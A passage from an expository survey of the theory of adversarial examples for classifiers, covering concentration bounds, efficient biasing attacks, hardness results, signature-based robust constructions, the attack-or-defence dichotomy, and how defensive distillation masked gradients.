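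Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without the initial error. Their theorem covers classifiers that are right about every unaltered input, and it counts any change of prediction as a success for the attacker. Inputs are points in the cube $[0,1]^n$. If the density of a class is nowhere above $U$ times the uniform density, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube, then the share of inputs in the class that the classifier gets wrong or that have an adversarial example within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

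$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The dimension $n$ doesn't appear in the bound. With $U = 2$ and a distance of 2, fewer than one input in a million is classified correctly and has no adversarial example within that distance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 2 corresponds to a typical change of 1.3 out of 256 brightness levels in each colour value.

The guarantee then depends on $U$, which is enormous for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated the volume that image classes occupy by fitting a box around each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, their average estimate puts $U$ above $10^{9700}$. With $U$ that large, the bound guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per value exceeds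 about 0.58. Turning the whole image grey produces a change of at most 0.25 on the same scale. The estimate is rough, because they had to expand a few hundred photographs per class to 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them, but it would have to be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude for the bound to be useful.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Image classes seem to meet this condition, but it isn't sufficient. The classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for photographs.

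In the 2026 paper's experiments, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, including adversarially trained ones, on images at four resolutions. The attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as the resolution rose. For one network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change that sufficed for 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. (The total $\ell_2$ distance roughly doubled, because the larger images have 39 times as many values.) So trained networks behave somewhat as the theorems would predict, even though images violate the theorems' assumptions. It is still unknown whether this comes from the data, the geometry or the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

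### From an existence proof to an attack

For random bits, nearby errors are certain to exist, so a defender can only hope that they are hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody largely ruled this out in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*. Their attack works whenever the input's coordinates are independent (a product distribution), and its budget is the number of coordinates it may change.

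The attack goes through the string from left to right and settles one bit at a time. At each point, the string has some chance of ending up as an error if coin tosses decide the remaining bits. This chance is 1% before the first bit is settled. After the last bit it is either 0% or 100%, and the attacker tries to make it 100%.

When the bits are fair, the attacker flips the next bit if its current value would lower the chance by at least some threshold $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it alone. Flipping works because the chance before a bit is the average of the chances after its two possible values, so if one value lowers it by $\tau$, the other raises it by $\tau$. When coordinates can take more than two values, the attacker also picks the best value whenever that would raise the chance by $\tau$.

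Under this rule, every large step goes up. Bits that make less difference than $\tau$ keep their values, and their small effects average out to zero, so over the whole string they add up to something like $\tau\sqrt{n}$. If $\tau$ is small enough compared with the initial error rate $\mu$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, these small effects rarely cancel the attacker's starting chance. And since the chance can't rise above 1, the attacker needs only about $1/\tau$ interventions on average. To reach a success rate of $\rho$, the theorem guarantees an average of at most

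$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

changed coordinates. For a fixed error rate this grows like $\sqrt{n}$, just as the distance in the existence proof does.

For the 10,000-bit strings, the formula gives about 46,000 flips, more than there are bits. With 1% error and 99% success, the number of flips drops below the length of the string only when $n$ passes about 212,000. The proven running time grows like $n^{12}/(\mu(1-\rho))^5$, which comes to $10^{68}$ steps here, far more than it would take to guess a 128-bit key. "Polynomial time" describes only how the running time grows with $n$, so this proof doesn't show that anyone could run the attack.

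*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed the first of these problems by measuring progress in ratios. When the chance is only 1%, a drop of one percentage point ends the attack, while a rise of one point only doubles the chance. The attacker therefore intervenes when a bit would multiply or divide the chance by at least $e^{\lambda}$. The attacker never lets the chance reach zero, so the attack always succeeds in an idealised version where the attacker knows every chance exactly.

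The number of flips follows from adding up logarithms. The chance has to rise from 0.01 to 1, which is a gain of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Each intervention gains at least $\lambda$, and each of the other bits loses at most $\lambda^2/2$ on average. If $K$ is the number of interventions, then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K] - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ here is about 0.03, so the attacker intervenes when a bit would change the chance by about 3%. The average number of interventions is then at most 303, almost exactly the distance within which McDiarmid's inequality guaranteed an error for 99% of strings. The full algorithm estimates the chances by sampling and gives up if they become too small to estimate. It still matches the existence bound up to a constant factor, and it runs in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\mu$ and the inverse of the allowed failure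 rate.

A rough calculation suggests that the real cost is also far below $10^{68}$. Take the classifier that errs on strings with at least 5,117 ones. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the chance of an error from 1% to about 1.027%. A million random completions of the string are enough to estimate the chance to within about 0.01 percentage points, so the attacker needs a few million queries per bit and some tens of billions in all. That is a lot of queries to send to somebody else's server but a modest computation for anyone who has the model. (Here, of course, an attacker who knows the rule can simply turn zeros into ones.)

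### What the attacker must be able to ask

The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to get the classifier's label for any string, draw fresh samples from the input distribution, and look up the true label of any string. The last requirement is demanding because most of the attacker's queries are random completions that have little to do with the original input, so the attacker can't assume that the original's true label still applies. For photographs, this would mean paying people to label billions of them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that an attacker who only wants to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not the new prediction is correct, doesn't need the true labels.

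Etesami and colleagues proved that an attack needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if it only queries strings near the original or fixes all its queries in advance. The intuition is the same as for the coin-tosser who attacked the linear classifier. If an attacker flips 304 random bits of a string with exactly 5,000 ones, the number of ones typically changes by about 17. The attacker needs 117 more ones, and the chance of getting them is less than one in ten billion. The efficient attack learns which bits matter from the classifier's behaviour across the whole space, then changes only a few of them.

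The theorems also leave room for hardness when errors are too rare to observe, because the attack's running time grows with $1/\mu$. Suppose a classifier of random bits errs only when the first 128 bits match the hidden string from the earlier thought experiment. A typical input is about 64 flips away from an error. But the error rate is $2^{-128}$, so every random completion the attacker tries is classified correctly and the estimated chance of an error stays at zero. For inputs with independent coordinates, hardness can therefore protect only a classifier whose errors are too rare for anyone to see on ordinary data, which rules out one that gets 1% of its test inputs wrong.

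The theorem doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Etesami and colleagues extended the algorithm to sequences in which later symbols depend on earlier ones, but there each change also affects the symbols that follow, so the attacker isn't making a small change to a given input. They also covered normally distributed inputs under the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes. They state that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

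### Gradient steps on random networks

The biasing attack doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside. Other theorems concern whether the ordinary gradient attack must succeed against a neural network. The first of these apply to untrained networks with random weights.

Consider a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x),$$

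where each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random, the entries of each $w_j$ are independent standard normal numbers, and the input $x$ has length 1. The sign of $f(x)$ is the label. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a ReLU and is the usual non-linear part of a network. For a typical input the score $f(x)$ is about 0.7 in size, and the gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. If the network were exactly linear near $x$, a step of length $1/\sqrt{d}$ along the gradient would change the score by about 0.7, which is enough to bring a typical score to zero. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that step is about 0.3% of the length of the input.

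The difficult part is proving that the network is close enough to linear over such a distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) does this for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and shows that gradient descent with small steps finds an adversarial example at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for most inputs. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) allows more hidden units than inputs and shows that one step is enough. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, with mild conditions on their widths. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a very deep random network can compute a nearly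 constant function.

A random network doesn't classify anything useful, so proofs are also needed for trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single gradient step applied to the input still fools networks after "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that in some settings, training a two-layer network produces one with adversarial examples even though a robust network would fit the same data.

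Practical networks move much further from their starting weights than lazy training allows, and adversarial training can defeat single-step attacks, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' digit network. These theorems explain why undefended networks are so easy to attack, but they explain much less about defended ones.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, gave an argument that applies to trained ReLU networks. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions. If it has $m$ output scores, adjusting about $m$ inputs is normally enough to control all the scores within one region. The attacker picks $m$ inputs and adjusts the same ones in each successive region until the scores match those of a chosen input from another class. However many adjustments this takes, only about $m$ inputs change.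 On a digit classifier with ten classes, changing 11 of the 784 pixels was enough to make the network output any other digit with high confidence. The argument assumes that inputs can take any real value, however large, so it doesn't directly apply to pixels with a fixed range. It also relies, without a full proof, on the network's weights being typical, and Shamir and colleagues describe the procedure as much slower than ordinary gradient attacks.

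### Finding adversarial examples is NP-hard in general

These cases are all easy, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region that produces a given kind of output. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in every case whether an adversarial example exists.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network. The puzzle is to decide whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false to satisfy all $m$ clauses in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A or B or not C".

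1. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x_i$" is $1 - x_i$.
2. For each clause, add up its three terms and cap the sum at 1. One ReLU does this, since $\min(1, s) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$. The result is 1 if the clause holds.
3. For each input, subtract its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which another ReLU can compute. This penalises answers such as "half true".
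4. Add everything up, and let the network answer "yes" if the total is above $m - \tfrac12$ and "no" otherwise.

An assignment that satisfies every clause has a total of exactly $m$, and if no such assignment exists, the total is at most $m - 1$ everywhere in the box. The attack starts from the input with every value at one half, which the network labels "no", and has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of one half. If "no" is the correct label throughout the box, an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed, on any network, would therefore solve every such puzzle.

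Even approximating the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest perturbation in $\ell_1$ distance to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is now the number of neurons. For a network with 100,000 neurons, that factor is about 11. Prach and Lampert cite hardness results of this kind as a reason to work with restricted networks whose robustness is easy to bound.

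### Why worst-case hardness protects no particular model

An NP-hardness proof concerns the hardest instances of a problem, so it shows only that no fast algorithm works for every network and every input. The networks in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, and the proof gives no reason to think that training a photo classifier produces anything comparable. Adversarial examples turned out to be easy to find for random networks, which are at least typical in a precise sense.

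Deciding whether an adversarial example exists also demands more than an attack does, because the algorithm must be right when the answer is no. That requires ruling out every point in a region, which is usually harder than confirming that an example exists. An attacker never has to do this, and can try another image if the search fails on one. The attacker also doesn't need the smallest perturbation, only one within the budget.

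Gilmer and colleagues noted that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so they searched with up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent instead. This search found errors close to typical points in a network that had made none in 20 million tests.

Cryptographers learned the same lesson from a system that Merkle and Hellman published in 1978. Its security seemed to rest on the knapsack problem, the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. But the system's lists needed a hidden structure so that the intended recipient could decrypt messages quickly. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that used this structure. The lists used in practice were therefore easy to solve, even though the general knapsack problem was as hard as before.

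A cipher needs average-case hardness, which means that an instance drawn at random by the key-generation procedure is hard with overwhelming probability. Premise 3 of the case for relying on difficulty requires the same of a classifier, with the training algorithm and the data distribution replacing the key-generation procedure. NP-hardness does not establish average-case hardness.

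## Problems where finding an adversarial example is provably hard

Marro and Lombardi note in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that average-case hardness is still very hard to prove for classifiers except in very specific cases. Garg and colleagues constructed one such case by attaching cryptographic data to every input of an ordinary classification problem. They proved that fooling the resulting classifier is as hard as forging a digital signature.

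### Signatures and error-correcting codes

A digital signature scheme gives its user two keys. The private signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that fits only that message. Anyone with the public verification key can check whether a signature fits a message. The scheme is secure if nobody with bounded computing power can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing the verification key and signatures on other messages. An attacker with unlimited time can always forge one by trying every possible string until one passes the check.

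An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some bits have flipped. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, and the reader takes a majority vote. Better codes tolerate flips in a constant fraction of the bits, wherever the flips fall.

### The signature construction

Garg and colleagues start with any problem whose inputs are bit strings, and any classifier $h$ that has a small error rate $\alpha$ on ordinary inputs but is easy to fool by flipping $b$ bits. They build a new problem from these and generate its examples as follows.

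1. Draw an input $x$ and its label $y$ from the original problem.
2. Generate a fresh signing key and verification key, for this input only.
3. Sign $x$.
4. Encode the verification key with the error-correcting code. The new input is $x$, the signature and the encoded key, one after the other. Its label is still $y$.

The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature on $x$. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns $h(x)$. Otherwise it returns the rejection symbol $\star$, and an attacker who altered the input loses the security game.

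Without the signature, an attacker could flip $b$ bits of $x$ as before. Garg and colleagues first considered using a single key pair for the whole problem, which has two drawbacks. First, the learner would need the verification key as well as examples, and if a learner may receive extra information, somebody could hand it a robust classifier. Second, only someone with the signing key could generate new examples. Attaching a fresh verification key to each input removes both drawbacks, but an attacker could then replace that key with their own and sign the altered $x$ with the matching signing key. The error-correcting code blocks this attack because replacing the encoded key takes more bit flips than the attacker is allowed.

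Let $n$ be the length of the encoded key, $e$ the share of its bits that may flip without harm, and $\ell(n)$ the length of the signature. The main theorem states that for attackers of any polynomial size $s(n)$,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{en,\,s}(h_n) \le \alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

while for unbounded attackers

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b+\ell(n)}(h_n) \ge \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h).$$

The budget $en$ in the first line grows in proportion to $n$. The signature can be much shorter, growing only as a power of $\log n$, so an unbounded attacker needs far fewer flips than the number at which bounded attackers still fail. Signatures this short exist if some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert. Most cryptographers think such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

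The proof turns any successful attacker into a forger. The forger receives a verification key, draws an $x$, asks for a signature on it, assembles the full input and runs the attacker on it. If the attacker stays within the budget, the encoded key remains readable. If the attacker returns the same $x$, the classifier answers $h(x)$, which is wrong with probability $\alpha$. To win with a different $x$, the attacker must supply a valid signature on a message that nobody signed, which is a forgery. The classifier contains no secret, so the defender can publish it in full and still rely on the hardness of forging signatures.

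### An example with 517 flips

The following numbers are invented. The original inputs are 784-pixel black-and-white pictures, with one bit per pixel. The original classifier gets 2% of them wrong, and flipping 5 bits is enough to fool it on 95% of them. The signature has 512 bits, and the code withstands 2,000 flips.

An unbounded attacker finds the 5 flips, tries the $2^{512}$ possible signatures until one fits the altered picture, and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 517 flips, and usually about 261, because the new signature agrees with the old one in about half of its bits. The attack works on at least 95% of the pictures.

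A bounded attacker with 2,000 flips has four options.

- Altering only the picture makes the signature invalid, and the classifier rejects the input.
- Altering only the signature leads to a rejection or, if the new signature happens to be valid, to the original answer.
- Altering the encoded key achieves nothing, because the classifier still decodes the original key.
- Altering the picture and attaching a valid signature would work, but it requires a forgery.

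So the risk stays at 2% unless the attacker can forge signatures. The attacker could use the 2,000 flips to replace the entire picture with a different one and would still fail. No classifier that examines only the picture could withstand that change.

### A classifier that must always answer

A classifier can't always reject an input. Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs and must choose a label even if the image looks suspicious. They therefore constructed a second problem, with labels 0 and 1 in equal numbers, in which the classifier never rejects.

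Each input contains a string $x$, a verification key and many copies of one signature. The signature is valid for $x$ if the label is 1, and is an invalid random string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. Both $x$ and the key are encoded with error-correcting codes, because otherwise an attacker could invalidate every copy by changing one bit of $x$.

To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy. With 10,000 copies, 2,000 flips leave at least 8,000 untouched. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature, but again has to forge it. An unbounded attacker can do this and write the forged signature over a single copy with at most 512 flips. This works on every input labelled 0, so the risk against unbounded attackers is at least one half. The risk against bounded attackers is negligible.

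This version shows that the gap doesn't depend on rejection, but the problem is even more artificial, because the label depends only on whether the signature is valid. Unlike the first construction, this one also can't be added to an existing classifier.

### When the learner faces the hard problem

The main theorem concerns only one classifier. Another classifier for the same problem might have no adversarial examples at all, in which case the defender wouldn't need cryptography. Garg and colleagues can't rule this out when the true labels are robust, as they are for photographs, because a classifier that computed those labels would be robust too. They prove the weaker result that if no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the original problem robustly, then every classifier that a polynomial-time algorithm learns for the new problem is vulnerable to unbounded attackers on nearly every input.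 The new problem still has a classifier that is robust against bounded attackers.

Problems where finding an adversarial example is provably hard come from research on tasks where learning a robust classifier is computationally hard. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but finding it is intractable for algorithms that only see averages over the data. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes comparable in size to the examples themselves, and shows that learning the task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) requires an efficient attacker in its definitions,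 on the grounds that adversarial examples are "less of a concern" if they are computationally hard to find.

### A gap implies hard problems

Conversely, a noticeable gap between the two risks implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. Garg and colleagues prove this by using the classifier to generate hard puzzles. For example, suppose the risk is 95% against unbounded attackers and 5% against bounded ones.

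1. Draw training data, train the classifier and draw a test input.
2. Write a logical formula that is true of exactly those inputs that are within the budget and fool the classifier. Solving the formula means finding an adversarial example. About 95% of such formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves at most about 5% of them.
3. Combine many formulas into one larger puzzle that asks for solutions to at least half of them. Nearly every such puzzle has a solution.
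4. Combine many of these larger puzzles and ask for solutions to them all. The chance that an efficient algorithm succeeds is now negligible.

If P were equal to NP, there would be no problems where adversarial examples exist but are hard to find. Anyone who proved that such a problem exists, without relying on unproven assumptions, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. A defender can at best hope for a proof that depends on an assumption, as most of cryptography does.

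The converse doesn't make the hardness useful for cryptography, because it gives a way to create puzzles without also producing their solutions, and encryption and signatures need both. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness also yields one-way functions, the basic building block for such schemes.

### Authentication instead of perception

The construction shows that computational difficulty can, in principle, protect a classifier that has adversarial examples. But the protection comes from authentication. A valid signature shows that $x$ hasn't changed since someone signed it, and the classifier inside is as easy to fool as before. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera signs an accurate picture of the altered sign, and the classifier misreads it despite the valid signature.

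The inputs also have to be signed before an attacker can change them. That is possible for a camera wired to a computer, but it makes no sense for spam or malware, where the attacker writes the input.

The construction is weaker than ordinary authentication in one respect: anyone can generate a key pair, so the classifier accepts pictures signed by anyone. Only the perturbation budget stops an attacker from writing in a new key and signing whatever they like, which would take a few thousand more bit changes. The defender has made that budget look generous by lengthening the input. In the invented example, the encodings of any two keys must differ in at least 4,001 places, or the decoder could confuse them after 2,000 flips. The encoded key therefore needs more than 8,000 bits, while the picture has only 784. A real attacker who can rewrite 2,000 bits of a file can usually rewrite all of it.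 A single trusted key, as in Garg and colleagues' first attempt, would be better engineering, since they abandoned it for reasons that concern the definition of a learning problem.

The classifier also rejects a picture if a single pixel changes by accident. This counts as a success for the defender in the security game, but a robust vision system ought to tolerate a little noise.

Garg and colleagues answer the objection that their problem is ad hoc by saying that nobody had proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. They also argue that there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input, so computationally bounded search may fall far short of unbounded search on more natural tasks too. Because some existing defences seem to resist attack, they suggest certifying robustness against bounded attackers only, which might give stronger guarantees for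 the same models.

The first point is fair, but the argument from the number of alterations is weak, because huge search spaces are often easy to search, as with the letter-swapping cipher and the linear classifier. Certificates against bounded attackers would be valuable, but someone would first have to identify the hard problem that protects an ordinary image classifier.

The little direct evidence on natural tasks suggests that an attacker with ordinary tools does almost as well as one with unlimited computing power. Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and compared it with the best result of seven standard attacks. On average, the best result overestimated the distance by between 2% and 5%. Larger networks could differ, and Garg and colleagues list as an open question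 whether computational robustness is possible for natural problems such as image classification.

### Either an attack or a defence

Gluch and colleagues ask a broader question that covers every learnable classification task. In their game, the attacker may submit any input, however far from a normal one. The defender answers and may also flag it as suspicious. The attacker has to cause errors while triggering flags about as often as natural inputs do.

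They define a transferable attack as a single procedure that succeeds in this way against every defender up to some size. An adversarial defence is a published model with a flagging rule, such that every attacker up to some size either causes few errors or triggers flags at an unusual rate. The 2026 version of their paper proves that every learnable classification task has at least one of the two. For a given size $S$, if the task can be learned with about $\sqrt{S}$ operations, then either an attack of size about $S$ beats all defenders of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$, or a defence of size about $S$ withstands all attackers of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$.

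The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which each player picks a circuit of size about $\sqrt{S}$. The defender's score is the chance of a correct answer plus the ability to tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones. Von Neumann's min-max theorem guarantees that each player has a best way to choose circuits at random, whatever the opponent does. A later theorem shows that a mixture of about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits is nearly as good. A single circuit containing the whole mixture has size about $\sqrt{S} \times \sqrt{S} = S$, which explains the quadratic gap.

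If the attacker has the advantage in the game, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If the defender has the advantage, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and secretly chooses between two flagging rules by coin toss. One rule flags inputs that the defender's mixture marks as suspicious, and the other flags inputs on which the mixture and the published model disagree. In classification each input has only one correct label, so a disagreement proves that at least one of the two is wrong.

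In 2024, Głuch and colleagues proved a precursor to this result that allowed a third possibility, a watermark. A watermark is a set of hidden test queries that a model's owner can use to prove that a copy is theirs. The newer proof shows that the watermark isn't needed when the gap is quadratic.

Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, because a defender can either use the defence or stop trying to build one. That is too optimistic for anyone who hopes to rely on adversarial examples being hard to compute. The guaranteed defence uses far more computation than its attackers, as in the earlier paper's rule of thumb, whereas in cryptography attackers need far more than defenders. If $S$ is $10^{12}$ and we ignore constants and logarithms, a defender who uses $10^{12}$ operations is safe from attackers who use a million.

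The guarantees are also modest. For a model that gets about 1% of natural inputs wrong, the theorem guarantees one of two outcomes. Either there is an attack that makes every small defender err at least 10% of the time, or there is a defence that limits every attacker. Against that defence, each attacker either causes errors less than 25% of the time or changes the flag rate by at least one in 20,000, a difference that could take millions of inputs to notice. The proof shows that the winning mixture exists, but gives no practical way to find it among the exponentially many circuits or to tell which outcome applies to a given task.

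Some tasks can be defended without relying on computational hardness. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is above an unknown threshold. The training examples place the threshold between two known numbers, and the defender flags every input that falls between them. This works however much computing power the attacker has, because the defender knows the correct answer for every other input.

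The task from Gluch and colleagues mentioned earlier is at the other extreme. It uses public-key encryption to defeat every defender up to a given size. Each natural input consists of a public key, a bit, and an encryption of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a learner can read from the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another, independent random bit next to it. A defender would have to break the encryption to label such an input better than by guessing, or even to notice when the two bits differ.

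The same method works on any classification task. It attaches an encryption of 0 to every natural input and flips the correct label if the encryption contains a 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, but an attacker who encrypts a random bit makes every efficient defender wrong about half the time. Garg and colleagues can make a task safe from bounded attackers within a budget by adding signatures, while Gluch and colleagues can make the same task indefensible in their game by adding encryption. Both results hold whatever the original task was, so they are not evidence about whether photographs or sentences are hard to attack.

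### Computation after the input arrives

In both signature constructions and the published defences in the dichotomy, the defender fixes the model before the attacker chooses an input. The defender could instead do extra work on each input as it arrives.

Marro and Lombardi describe a simple version called Counter-Attack. The defender runs an exact attack with budget $\varepsilon$ from each input, and certifies the model's answer only if the attack finds no input within $\varepsilon$ that gets a different label. An adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified input is never certified, because the original input is within $\varepsilon$ of it and gets a different label. An attacker with a larger budget has to find a misclassified input whose whole $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood gets the same wrong label.

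Marro and Lombardi proved that this second task is among the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains NP and that complexity theorists believe is harder. They showed that training a network to be robust on even one input is equally hard, whereas attacking an ordinary network is only NP-hard. Counter-Attack therefore reverses the defender's usual disadvantage, but the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every certificate. All these results concern only the worst case.

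Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues prove an average-case result for generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. Their task uses a long computation with no known shortcut, where each step depends on the result of the one before. A question of level $\ell$ contains the state after $\ell$ steps and a short proof that the state is genuine. A valid answer is any genuine state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, so every valid answer can also serve as a question of a higher level. Nearly all natural questions have low levels.

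A trained model can store some states from the computation and return a suitable one. This works on natural questions, but an attacker can break it.

1. Ask the model a question of low level.
2. Use its answer as the next question, and repeat. The level rises each time.
3. Stop at the first question that the model gets wrong. If training took $S$ steps, the model has no states much beyond level $S$, so this happens after at most about $2\sqrt{S}$ rounds.
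4. Submit that question in encrypted form. Half of all natural questions are encrypted too, so the defender can't see that the level is unusually high.

The encryption is fully homomorphic, so anyone can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it. A defender who works after seeing the question can take the state inside it and run the computation $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further. An attacker who performs about $S$ operations can't produce a question much above level $S$, so about $\sqrt{S}$ steps are always enough. This active defender therefore does less computation than the attacker. With $S = 10^{12}$, and again ignoring constants and smaller factors, the attacker needs up to two million rounds to defeat the published model, while the defender needs about a million steps per question.

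The theorem limits the published model to well below $\sqrt{S}$ computation per answer. Without this limit, the defender could publish the program that continues the computation, and the advantage of waiting would disappear. The result therefore compares a fixed model that uses little computation with a defender who can use more per question.

A second theorem avoids this by using data in place of time. The level of a question is now the number of different signatures someone must have collected to produce it, and only fresh samples contain new signatures. A defender who trained on about $K$ samples can answer correctly by drawing about $\sqrt{K}$ more after seeing the question. No polynomial amount of computation is enough for a published model to answer correctly, because it can't collect new signatures.

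These proofs need much stronger assumptions than Garg and colleagues' construction. Both use an identity-based form of fully homomorphic encryption. The theorem about time also assumes computations that nobody can speed up much by working in parallel, and short proofs that a user can update after every step. The theorem about data also assumes unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that someone holds many signatures without revealing any of them.

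When the gap is slightly less than quadratic, the task about time has neither a transferable attack nor a published defence, so the dichotomy can fail for generative tasks. It is still an open question whether every generative task has one or the other when the gap is quadratic.

Gluch and colleagues present the theorems as formal support for experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they had more computation per query. They acknowledge that the link is loose, because their active defender performs a separate, certified computation and doesn't use the trained model. The active defender's advantage also disappears for classification, where a defender can publish a model with a rule that runs the active defence and flags any disagreement, since two correct labels must agree. This published defence needs about as much computation as the active one's training and later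 work combined.

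## Obfuscated gradients: how they stop a search and how they failed

The signature constructions come with a proof that adversarial examples are hard to compute. Designers of ordinary image classifiers had no such proof, and many relied on the weaker evidence that the known attacks failed when they ran them. The attacks often failed because of gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help to find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design.

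### Defensive distillation

An early and influential case was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the network's scores $z_i$ (called logits) into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

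The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probability it gives to every label.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these probabilities in place of the true labels.
4. Put the second network to use with the temperature set back to 1.

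Papernot and colleagues tested this with an attack that changes the most influential input values, up to 112 of them. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong labels. On MNIST digits, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of these attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a network distilled at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

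They believed that distillation had made the model smoother. At a high temperature, the output probabilities react less to changes in the input, and they expected training to build this lower sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1. They said this needed further formal analysis.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave a different explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Because training pushes the probabilities towards the labels, a network whose softmax divides every logit by a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times as large. The logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits' average total size as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

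Suppose an ordinary network's top logit is 5 above the runner-up, which gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.7%. In the distilled network the gap is 500, and the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of that probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it becomes zero too, and the attack has no direction to follow. But the image is no further from the boundary between the two labels, because although the gap is 100 times as large, every change to a pixel also changes it by 100 times as much.

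Papernot and colleagues' own measurements fit this account. Distillation increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000.

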